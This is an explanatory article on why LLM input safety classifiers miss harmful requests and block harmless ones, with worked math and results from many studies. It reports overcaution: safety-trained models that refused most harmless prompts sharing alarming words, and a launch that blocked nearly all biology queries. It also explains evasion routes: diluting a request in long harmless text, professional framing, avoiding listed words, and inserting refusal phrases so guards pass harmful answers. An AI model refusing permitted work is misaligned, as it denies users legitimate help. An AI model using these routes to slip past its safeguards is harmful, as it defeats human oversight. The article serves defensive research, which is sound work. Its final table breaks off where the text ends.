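# Why safety classifiers that match words and meanings fail on long, role-played or divided requests

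## What is an input safety classifier, and how is it scored?

An input safety classifier is a program that reads what a user sends to an AI model and decides whether the model may answer it. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use these classifiers to stop requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and the like. The assistants are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text they receive. When the classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it, give it to a weaker model, or send it to a slower and more careful check. Anthropic did the first two with Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5.

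Input classifiers pass some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. These errors become more common when the text is very long, when the request is presented as fiction or with a claimed professional purpose, and when a user divides a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless alone. They depend partly on what each classifier reads and partly on how high its confidence must be before it flags a request.

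### Where the classifier sits

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users get round that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Google DeepMind built against requests for help with cyberattacks. It starts from the premise that current refusal training is not robust enough, so a developer needs a separate system to monitor incoming requests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also presents classifiers as a layer on top of the model's own training, so that one may still work if the other fails.

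*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", sorts these outside safeguards along six dimensions. The first is whether the safeguard acts before the model starts work, while the model processes the text, or after it has written an answer. The second is whether the safeguard uses fixed rules, a statistical model or another language model. The third is how much text it judges at once, which can be single words, a whole prompt or a whole conversation. The other three are whether the safeguard alters the input to test it, whether it needs access to the model's internals, and whether it gives reasons for its verdicts.

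An input classifier saves time by checking a request before the model answers. When Wang and colleagues ran the same detector before and after the model, running it after always added more delay because it had to wait for the answer. But an input classifier must assess a request without access to the model's reply.

### Five kinds of classifier

Language models and most classifiers process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues protected had a context window of about 1.04 million tokens, the length of several novels, and a classifier may have to judge all of that text.

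A word-list filter flags text containing listed terms or patterns. It needs almost no computing power, less than any other kind of classifier, and anyone can look up why it flagged a text. However, it can't detect anything that isn't on its list.

An embedding comparison goes by subject instead of exact wording. A small language model, the encoder, turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The filter then measures how close the text lies to known harmful requests, or passes the numbers to a small classifier trained on examples of both sorts. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter of the second type. Their encoder reduces each prompt to 384 numbers, written *x*. In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a constant:

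*z* = *w*·*x* + *b*

It then squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The filter blocks the prompt if *p* reaches 0.25. The whole process took 53 milliseconds on average, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta. But similar subjects don't reliably indicate similar intent, since a chemistry teacher and a poisoner may use much the same words.

Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. They process the text as a sequence, so the label can depend on how sentences relate to each other. *TWGuard* (2026) explains that in the Llama Guard design, the model's first output token is the verdict and its probability is the score. Guard models commonly have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, which makes them slow. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared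 their 0.3-billion-parameter classifier with larger guard models on the same hardware. On short prompts, it took 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter guard model took 426. Size was only part of the reason, since a 27-billion-parameter model took 85 milliseconds because it writes a single yes or no, while the 8-billion-parameter model writes structured text.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for every token of a prompt, rather than on the text itself. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation, and its running cost is close to that of a word list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter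 classifier takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot use a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations.

The option that needs the most computing power is a general language model that receives a written policy along with the text and works out whether the text breaks it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models do this, and write out their reasoning before the verdict. Older kinds of trained classifier learn the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so they need new training when the policy changes, whereas the developer of a policy model only has to edit the document. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service, and in some recent launches OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety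 reasoning. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy.

Classifiers that need little compute remain in use because there are so many requests to check. At the speeds that Zaratiana and colleagues measured, processing a million short prompts one at a time would take the 8-billion-parameter guard model about 118 hours and the compact one about 7. Users also notice the delay on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. Many developers therefore screen every request with a small classifier and run a larger one only on those that look suspicious.

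### Two errors and one threshold

Most of these classifiers produce a score, a number that rises with the apparent danger of the text. The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags. Three rates then describe how well it does:

- Unsafe recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, equal to one minus unsafe recall.
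- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

A miss does not always lead to harm, since the model may still refuse. Wang and colleagues tested both the classifier and the model with nine kinds of jailbreak aimed at Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The original Llama Guard, placed in front of the model, missed 70% of the attack prompts on average, but only 22.7% of attacks produced a seriously harmful answer. Without any guard, the figure was 23.7%. The classifier was mostly catching prompts that the model would have refused anyway, so recall alone can overstate how much harm a classifier prevents.

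Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Improving one without worsening the other requires a better classifier. This trade-off appeared when Kramár and colleagues gave two Gemini models the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions chosen for their resemblance to attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of the attack prompts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless questions. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

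Developers have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. When choosing thresholds for their probes, Kramár and colleagues counted a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss, and as 25 times as bad as a false positive on a harmless security question. For biology, Anthropic put more weight on avoiding misses. In its August 2026 account of Fable 5's biology safeguards, it said that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

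A common way to set the threshold is to start from a false positive budget, the share of harmless prompts the developer accepts being flagged. In the procedure described in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), the developer scores a collection of harmless prompts and puts the threshold where only the budgeted share scores higher. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% budget, ten score above the threshold. The threshold's reliability depends on how well the collection represents real prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% budget using curated instructions, then applied the same threshold to prompts from real users. One detector, which uses the internal numbers of the model Llama-2, flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts in one set of real conversations and 20.0% in another. Real users write in ways that curated prompts do not cover, and some of their harmless prompts score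 high.

### What happens when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. So 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, or about 0.9%.

The general rule gives the precision, the share of flags that are right, in terms of the share of requests that are harmful, *π*:

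precision = *π* × recall / (*π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × false positive rate)

When *π* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. This effect tends not to show up in published test results, because test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic does. Ahmed and colleagues report 93.6% precision, 94.7% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate for the simplest version of Reflex-Guard, on a test in which roughly half the prompts were harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be under 0.2% if one request in 10,000 were harmful.

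In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found the same gap in detectors that look for AI agents diverted from their task by planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in the eleven earlier evaluations they audited. One of their own detectors would rank a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

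Deployed filters therefore run at false positive rates far below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their comparisons so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of requests, counting both correct and mistaken flags. There are exceptions, such as the biology filter on Fable 5. A developer can also tolerate more false positives where a flag only triggers a second check, but very few where a filter covers all of a service's traffic and refuses flagged requests outright.

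That strictness lowers recall, as a simplified model illustrates. In the model, the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the example's 90% recall and 1% false positive rate. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises. Its last column assumes that something has weakened the evidence in the harmful requests, lowering their scores by one standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's spread.

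| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged, per million | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Share of flags that are right | Caught when the evidence is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 98 | 0.2% | 83 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 61 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 46 | 31% | 13 |

The pattern matters more than the exact figures, because real scores do not follow neat bell curves and a stronger classifier sets the two groups further apart. At a 5% false positive rate, the weaker evidence makes the filter miss about a seventh of the harmful requests it would otherwise catch. At 0.1%, it makes the filter miss more than half. If the threshold is high enough that the filter rarely flags ordinary users, a harmful request can get past by looking only somewhat less suspicious than usual.

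## What do word lists and embeddings miss?

A word-list filter checks the words in a text, and an embedding filter mostly checks the text's subject. But whether a request is harmful depends on what the user is asking for and why. Both kinds of filter therefore miss harmful requests that avoid the usual vocabulary and flag harmless ones that use it.

### Matching words

A word-list filter first normalises the text by changing capitals to small letters, evening out spacing and punctuation, and often cutting words back to their stems, so that "bombing" and "bombed" both become "bomb". It then searches the text for each entry on its list, which may be a word, a phrase or a pattern, and flags the text if it finds one. Some filters instead give each entry a number of points and flag the text when the total for the entries found passes a threshold.

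If "bomb" is on the list, the filter will flag a student's question about how not to bomb the test. Any reader can tell from the word "test" that the student is worried about an exam, but the filter doesn't use that word. A developer can add "bomb the test" as an exception, but will then need others for auditions, job interviews and stand-up routines. Changing how strictly the filter matches doesn't solve the problem either. A filter that searches for the letters "kill" anywhere will flag "skill", while one that accepts only the whole word will miss "killing" unless someone has listed that too.

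Researchers measure how often filters wrongly block harmless prompts by testing them on collections of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. One of the best-known collections, XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), has 250 such prompts, and a good filter should allow them all.

Some of these mistakes come from ignoring the difference between using a term and mentioning it. Someone who writes "I hate you" to a colleague uses the sentence, while someone who asks for twenty paraphrases of it only mentions it, as a translator, a historian or a content moderator might. A word list treats both messages the same because they contain the same phrase. People who label test data can also make this mistake. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small guard models, found that an English benchmark had labelled the paraphrase request as harmful.

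Word lists also miss anything their writers didn't think to include, such as a synonym, a roundabout description or the same request in another language. The HaloGuard developers ran into this when they used language models to translate their training data. The models sometimes refused, and the developers tried to filter out those refusals by looking for typical English refusal wording. A refusal in Swahili therefore got through and went into the data labeled "harmless". The developers replaced the word filter with an embedding filter.

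### Comparing embeddings

The new filter used a multilingual encoder to turn each translation into an embedding, then compared it with the embeddings of 16 stored refusal phrases. If the highest similarity exceeded 0.72, the filter discarded the text.

The usual measure for this comparison is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

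where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The method suited the HaloGuard developers' task because refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, which left a wide gap for the threshold. Refusals resemble one another because they all do the same simple thing in similar words. A safety filter compares text with known harmful requests instead of refusal phrases, and some harmless requests closely resemble these.

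In a toy example, a filter represents each text with three numbers. The first measures how much the text is about houses and locks, and the second how much it asks for instructions. The third is positive if the text concerns the user's own property and negative if it concerns someone else's. The filter has stored one harmful request, "How can I get into my neighbour's house without a key?", as (9, 4, −1).

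| New text | Embedding | Similarity to the stored request |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I open the door of a house that isn't mine?" (harmful) | (8, 5, −1) | 0.990 |
| "How do I stop people opening my door without a key?" (harmless) | (8, 5, 1) | 0.969 |
| "What's the easiest way into a house whose owner is away?" (harmful) | (7, 6, −1) | 0.959 |
| "How do I bake bread at home?" (harmless) | (0, 5, 1) | 0.376 |

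For the first text, the top of the fraction is 9×8 + 4×5 + (−1)×(−1) = 93, and the product of the two lengths is 93.9. For the second, the top is 91 and the lengths are the same. The filter easily separates texts about houses from texts about bread, but the worried homeowner's text scores between those of the two would-be intruders, so no threshold would block both intruders' texts and allow the homeowner's.

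The third number is the only one that bears on harm, and it is small next to the others. In general, take two texts with the same subject and opposite purposes. If the subject contributes a length *s* to each embedding and the purpose contributes *t*, in opposite directions, their similarity is

(*s*² − *t*²) / (*s*² + *t*²)

When the purpose contributes a tenth as much as the subject, the similarity is 0.98. The purpose would have to contribute a third as much to lower it to 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and purpose is unlikely to be confined to one of them. But an encoder built to put texts on similar subjects close together probably won't place these two far apart.

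Storing more harmful requests reduces misses, because a new harmful request is then more likely to lie near a stored one. It also makes false positives more likely, because every stored request has harmless neighbours. Long texts are also hard to classify, because the encoder has to cut them short or average over them.

A classifier trained on the embeddings, like the one in Reflex-Guard, can do better than a fixed similarity rule. In the toy example, it could put nearly all its weight on the third number and sort the three questions about houses correctly. This works only if the encoder preserves the difference in purpose and the training examples show that purpose matters more than subject, which many training sets don't show.

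### One cause, two kinds of error

Raising a classifier's threshold normally reduces false positives and increases misses, but when the classifier relies on the wrong feature, both errors can increase. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found this in language models given extra training to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They tested the models on 289 attacks written to avoid the usual warning signs and 61 harmless technical texts that used security terms.

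Before the extra training, a version of Llama-3 refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. After one common form of that training, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless texts. Li and Zhao attribute this result to training that taught the model to react to certain words and patterns. A change of threshold could not have produced it, because that would have moved both refusal rates in the same direction. A version trained by Meta refused only 0.2% of the harmless texts, though it also refused fewer attacks than its starting model. The figures count the models' own refusals, not flags from a separate filter, and the researchers chose the attacks to expose reliance on keywords.

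### Trained models learn the same shortcut

Training can teach guard models and activation probes something close to a word list, even though they aren't built with one. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and a word appears in 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A classifier that checks only for that word will be right 95% of the time. A simple statistical classifier weights the word by the logarithm of the ratio between those frequencies, ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which counts strongly towards "harmful". Once a classifier has learned to rely on the word, only the 5% of examples it still gets wrong push it to learn about a request's purpose.

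According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a model that finds a predictive feature may come to depend on it entirely, even if the feature is an accident of how someone collected the data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) reported that guard models rely heavily on keywords associated with the training labels, and do much worse when those keywords shift. Part of their method was to add many words typical of one label to a prompt. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, object that this may also change what the prompt means.

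A cleaner test is to keep a request's vocabulary and change its purpose. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They hid one token at a time in 150 harmful prompts to see how much each affected the model's tendency to refuse. Another language model then wrote a harmless version of each prompt that kept the most influential words but had an educational or defensive purpose. A human expert checked a sample of these harmless versions and judged 98.67% of them harmless.

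After standard safety training, the model refused 148 of the 150 harmful prompts (98.67%) and 142 of their 150 harmless partners (94.67%). The first figure alone would make the training look very successful.

This test measured the model's own refusals, not the verdicts of a separate filter. Its harmless prompts were also harder than ordinary traffic because they kept the words most likely to trigger a refusal. But the same safety training also raised the model's refusal rate on more ordinary prompts, from 0% to 70% on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest.

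The training records suggest how this happened. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In roughly the first 40 steps, it learned to base refusals on the formatting markers around the prompt, and in the next 60, on sensitive words. By then its reward was close to the maximum, so it had almost nothing more to gain from learning to tell harmful purposes from harmless ones, and it largely stopped improving.

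Activation probes, which classify prompts using the protected model's internal numbers, depended on vocabulary rather than intent in *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 study of several language models. With the original wording, a random harmful prompt always scored above a random harmless one. After the researchers removed telltale words, the harmful prompt scored higher less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the words may have changed the prompts in other ways, but a probe that tracked intent should not have reversed its ranking.

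Words can also become a false sign of safety. Feng and colleagues studied guard models that judge answers rather than prompts. One widely used training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "harmless". Each label is reasonable, but a guard model trained on them learns that refusal wording means safety. The researchers added refusal wording to harmful answers without removing the harmful content. For a guard model trained on that set, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.72% of cases, compared with 0.71% for unrelated sentences. The guard caught only 67% of the harmful answers without the added phrases, so the phrases made it miss more than half of the answers it had caught.

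Two guards trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help, were much less affected. Refusal wording changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases, hardly more often than unrelated sentences did. These guards also used different models, so the result is consistent with variety helping but doesn't prove it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Ordinary tests can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the test prompts often share superficial patterns with the training data. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) gives an example from a public sample of AI agents' work, where simple features such as word choice and length were enough to separate attacks from honest runs. A classifier could score well on that sample using only these features, without identifying what makes a run an attack.

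*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. An IBM model's score fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had much less room to fall because it was not far above chance on the public prompts.

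The models may have done better on the public prompts because they were trained on them or on close copies. Young's data fit that explanation but can't establish it, as Young acknowledges. The drop could also reflect the kind of prompt, because many of the new ones presented a harmful request as professional work, while public benchmarks contain many blunt requests. The mix of labels differed too, with 135 of the 145 new prompts harmful, but that can't explain much of the drop. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. These figures are rough, partly because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts rather than the 1,445 that Young reports. The margin of error for the new prompts is also about eight percentage points, because there are so few of them.

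In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of one guard model, each on a different public collection, and tested them all on the same prompts, taken from the test sets of all three collections. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

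| Training collection | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test, the version trained on the matching collection did best, by about 6 to 15 points. This happened even though Islam and colleagues built the model to weigh the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt against the most plausible harmful one, which should discourage snap judgements based on keywords. Wording is probably only part of the explanation, since the definition of harm also differs between collections. A guard model learns its training collection's rules along with its vocabulary, so a developer who wants to know how it will do on a particular service needs test prompts from that service.

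### Training on pairs that share words

The main remedy is to choose training data in which individual words don't predict the label. For each harmful prompt, the developer adds a harmless one on the same subject with much the same words. If a word appears equally often in harmful and harmless prompts, the ratio of its frequencies is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0, so the word on its own doesn't count towards either label. The classifier then has to use whatever else distinguishes the two prompts, ideally their purpose.

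Liu and colleagues tested the paired examples separately from the other parts of their method. Averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, their model refused 74.33% after standard reinforcement training and 28.67% when they added the paired examples. The share of harmful prompts handled safely fell only slightly, from 99.91% to 98.40%. In a related experiment with a simpler form of training, pairs that shared influential words led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than pairs that shared random words, and preserved more of the model's resistance to harmful ones.

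Training on the pairs also made the model rely more on formatting, because sensitive words were no longer so useful. Removing the usual markers around a prompt now reduced safe handling by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 6.5 after standard training. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training that made the model give the same verdict with the markers hidden. The full method greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts in the original test of 150 pairs, but the model still refused 32.67% of them, along with 98.00% of the harmful ones.

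HaloGuard applies the idea to an input classifier. Its developers wrote a detailed policy, divided the harms it covers into narrow types, and generated harmful prompts with harmless counterparts for each type. For example, someone planning arson and a fire investigator may both write about accelerants, so the training data includes prompts of both kinds. Each harmless prompt takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or medicine. The developers kept each pair together when dividing the data, because if one prompt had been in the training set and the other in the test set, the test would partly have measured whether the classifier recognised the subject.

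The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 across seven English benchmarks. The best of the other open guard models compared, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. The HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate may be lower on everyday traffic, because benchmarks like these contain many borderline cases, but it would have to be much lower before a large service could use the model to refuse requests outright.

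It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the pairs, because the developers report no comparison that removes only the pairs. They also used about 1.23 million training prompts, many of them disguised or reformatted. They took the style of some of these prompts from the training portions of Aegis, WildGuard and ToxicChat, then used the test portions of the same collections as benchmarks. The results of Islam and colleagues suggest that this alone could improve the results by several points. The report also gives two different false positive rates for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

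The HaloGuard developers argue that the true miss rate is lower than 9.5%. They reviewed many of the errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, like the request for paraphrases. Correcting the labels lowered the miss rate to 3.1%. Some of their examples are convincing, but they judged every case by the policy they had used to train the model, so the lower figure partly measures whether the model learned that policy.

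The clearest remaining weakness is that a classifier can judge a prompt by its language, just as it can by its words. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with danger and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair into 46 languages. This reduced the problem, but on a multilingual test the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages. The developers attribute this to limited training data in those languages, and say the Indic ones mainly need more and cleaner examples of harmless prompts that are close to the boundary with harmful ones.

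## Why does long surrounding text hide a harmful request?

A classifier that flags a harmful request presented alone may pass the same request inside a long document, because the request has less influence on the score. This can happen in three ways. The classifier may cut the text off at a length limit before reaching the request. It may average over the whole text, so that thousands of harmless words outweigh a few harmful ones. Or, if it is a language model, its attention may spread over so many tokens that the harmful ones barely affect the score. Raising the length limit prevents the first problem, but the extra text can make the other two worse.

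### Text beyond the length limit

Many systems truncate texts that exceed a classifier's maximum length, so anything beyond the limit has no effect on the score. If a short harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of 6,400 tokens, a filter that processes only 256 of them has about a 4% chance of including it. Otherwise, the filter scores only harmless text, and flags it no more often than any other harmless text.

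This calculation assumes that all the harm lies in one short passage, which is often untrue of long harmful prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard, a filter that stores 50 harmless and 50 harmful examples and scores a new text by the examples it most resembles. It makes this comparison twice, once with embeddings from a small encoder that has a 256-token limit and once with a language model's activations at the last token. Ronchetti ran it with two 4-billion-parameter models on texts of up to about 6,500 tokens and measured how often a random harmful text scored above a random harmless one (guessing would give 50%).

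Truncation did surprisingly little damage in content moderation. On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, the embedding comparison still ranked the harmful text higher 78.5% of the time, averaged over the two models. When Ronchetti scored separate 256-token pieces from different parts of these texts, the figure was between 80.8% and 87.5% for every piece. The harmful subject ran through the whole prompt, so almost any piece revealed it.

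The activation comparison covered the whole text but did worse. Its figure fell from 74.2% on texts of up to 256 tokens to 55.4% on texts of more than 1,000. Most of that fall came from comparing long texts with stored examples that were all short. Activations at the last token shift as a text grows, so the long texts no longer resembled the short examples of either kind. When Ronchetti compared long texts with long examples, the figure recovered to 72.2%. Scoring the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 82.8%, so using only the last token had probably also lost some of the evidence.

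Ronchetti's other test concerned hallucination, not harm. The filter had to decide whether a source passage supported an answer. The passage came first, so in every text of more than 1,000 tokens, the encoder's limit cut off both the question and the answer, and the embedding comparison could do no better than guessing. But it also did little better than guessing on short texts that fitted within the limit, and when Ronchetti replaced the encoder with one that could take in the whole text. A supported answer is usually about the same thing as an unsupported one, so their embeddings are hard to tell apart.

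### Averaging over the whole text

Many classifiers score each token or passage and then combine the scores into one, a step called pooling. The simplest method is to average them. For example, the basic activation probe that Kramár and colleagues used as a baseline multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights and averages the results.

Suppose that each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +4, that each of *n* harmless tokens around it scores −1, and that the filter flags any text whose average is above 0. The average is

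(50 × 4 − *n*) / (50 + *n*) = (200 − *n*) / (50 + *n*)

This is positive only while *n* is below 200, so a long paragraph of harmless text is enough to stop the filter from flagging the request, even though every harmful token still scores +4.

In general, if *m* harmful tokens score *a* each and *n* harmless ones score −*b* each, the average stays positive while *n* is below *ma*/*b*. The result therefore depends on the proportion of harmful text, not the total length. In the example, the request triggers the filter only if it makes up more than a fifth of the text, so a request of 500 tokens could have nearly 2,000 harmless tokens around it and still be caught.

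Lowering the threshold for long texts stops working as the texts get longer. The 50 harmful tokens raise the average by 250 / (*n* + 50) compared with a harmless text of the same length. That is a full point when *n* is 200 but less than 0.01 when *n* is 32,000. The averages of harmless texts differ from one another by much more than 0.01, so a threshold low enough to catch the request would also flag a large share of ordinary long documents.

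This dilution comes from averaging, so it doesn't affect every filter. It doesn't affect a word list that flags any match, though a long harmless text is more likely to contain a listed word by chance. Kramár and colleagues avoided dilution in some of their newer probes by using the highest token scores instead of the average.

### Attention spread over more tokens

Guard models use attention, which lets them draw more heavily on some tokens than on others. When a guard model computes its verdict, each of its attention heads, which weight tokens independently, scores every token in the text. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The head then passes on an average of the information at all the tokens, using those weights.

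Suppose that *m* harmful tokens all score *d* higher than the *n* harmless ones. Each harmful token then gets *e*^*d* times the weight of a harmless token, and the harmful tokens' share of the attention is

*m* *e*^*d* / (*m* *e*^*d* + *n*)

With *d* = 3, a harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The table shows what happens to a 50-token request as the surrounding text grows, with the average score from the previous example for comparison.

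| Harmless tokens | Request's share of the text | Average score | Request's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1.50 | 95% |
| 200 | 20% | 0.00 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | −0.76 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1.2% | −0.94 | 20% |
| 32,000 | 0.16% | −0.99 | 3% |

Attention holds out much longer than a plain average, but it still loses. To keep the request's share at some fixed level *c*, the score advantage has to be

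*d* = ln(*n*/*m*) + ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

so it must grow with the logarithm of *n*. Every doubling of the harmless text requires another 0.69. Keeping the share at 83% as the harmless text grows from 200 to 32,000 tokens would mean raising *d* from 3 to about 8.1. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove the same relation. They also show that it is peculiar to softmax, which never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. With a function that can give zero weight, a large enough advantage lets the model ignore the harmless tokens altogether, however many there are.

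In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that a model can't learn a large enough advantage in attention score to keep its focus sharp in texts of every length. A language model's finite vocabulary limits the gap between its highest and lowest attention scores, so once the text is long enough, every token's weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. They also trained a small model to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but spread towards an even split as they kept doubling the size of the set.

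How long is "long enough" depends on the gap. When Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the gap averaged 5.7 across its attention heads and reached 14.8 in the sharpest head. If a head used its whole gap to favour the 50 harmful tokens over 32,000 harmless ones, the harmful tokens could get at most about 32% of its attention at the average gap, but over 99.9% at the largest. So the theorem doesn't rule out good detection at the lengths people use, provided that a few sharp heads attend to the harmful tokens and the rest of the model uses their output.

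### How much guard models miss in long text

The largest direct measurement comes from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, August 2026). They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. They took labelled prompts and answers from 17 public safety benchmarks and placed each one in neutral Wikipedia text, at eight total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the surrounding text harmless, they discarded any passage flagged by at least one of a group of guard models. The test contained 17,600 harmful texts and 12,800 harmless ones.

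The guards flagged an average of 76.0% of the harmful texts at 256 words and 25.1% at 32,768 words. These averages exclude the two loose settings; with them, the rate fell from 73.1% to 23.0%. About three fifths of the loss had happened by 4,096 words. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, a 2025 study, found a similar weakness in general-purpose language models used to detect toxic or hateful language, whose recall fell as more harmless sentences surrounded the harmful ones.

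To measure how much of the loss came from length itself, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole text. This kept the harmful share constant as the text grew. Recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points compared with 51 in the main test. If the effects of length and dilution simply add up, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the loss. The control may understate the effect of length. A guard needs to detect only one of the many copies, so the control can't measure how much harder a single passage is to find in a longer text.

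Recall on harmless texts (the share that the guards correctly passed) changed by only 1.3 points on average. But it rose in some configurations and fell in others, as the results for six of them show.

| Guard model | Harmful flagged, 256 words | Harmful flagged, 4,096 words | Harmful flagged, 32,768 words | Harmless flagged, 256 words | Harmless flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
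| PolyGuard (7B) | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B, strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
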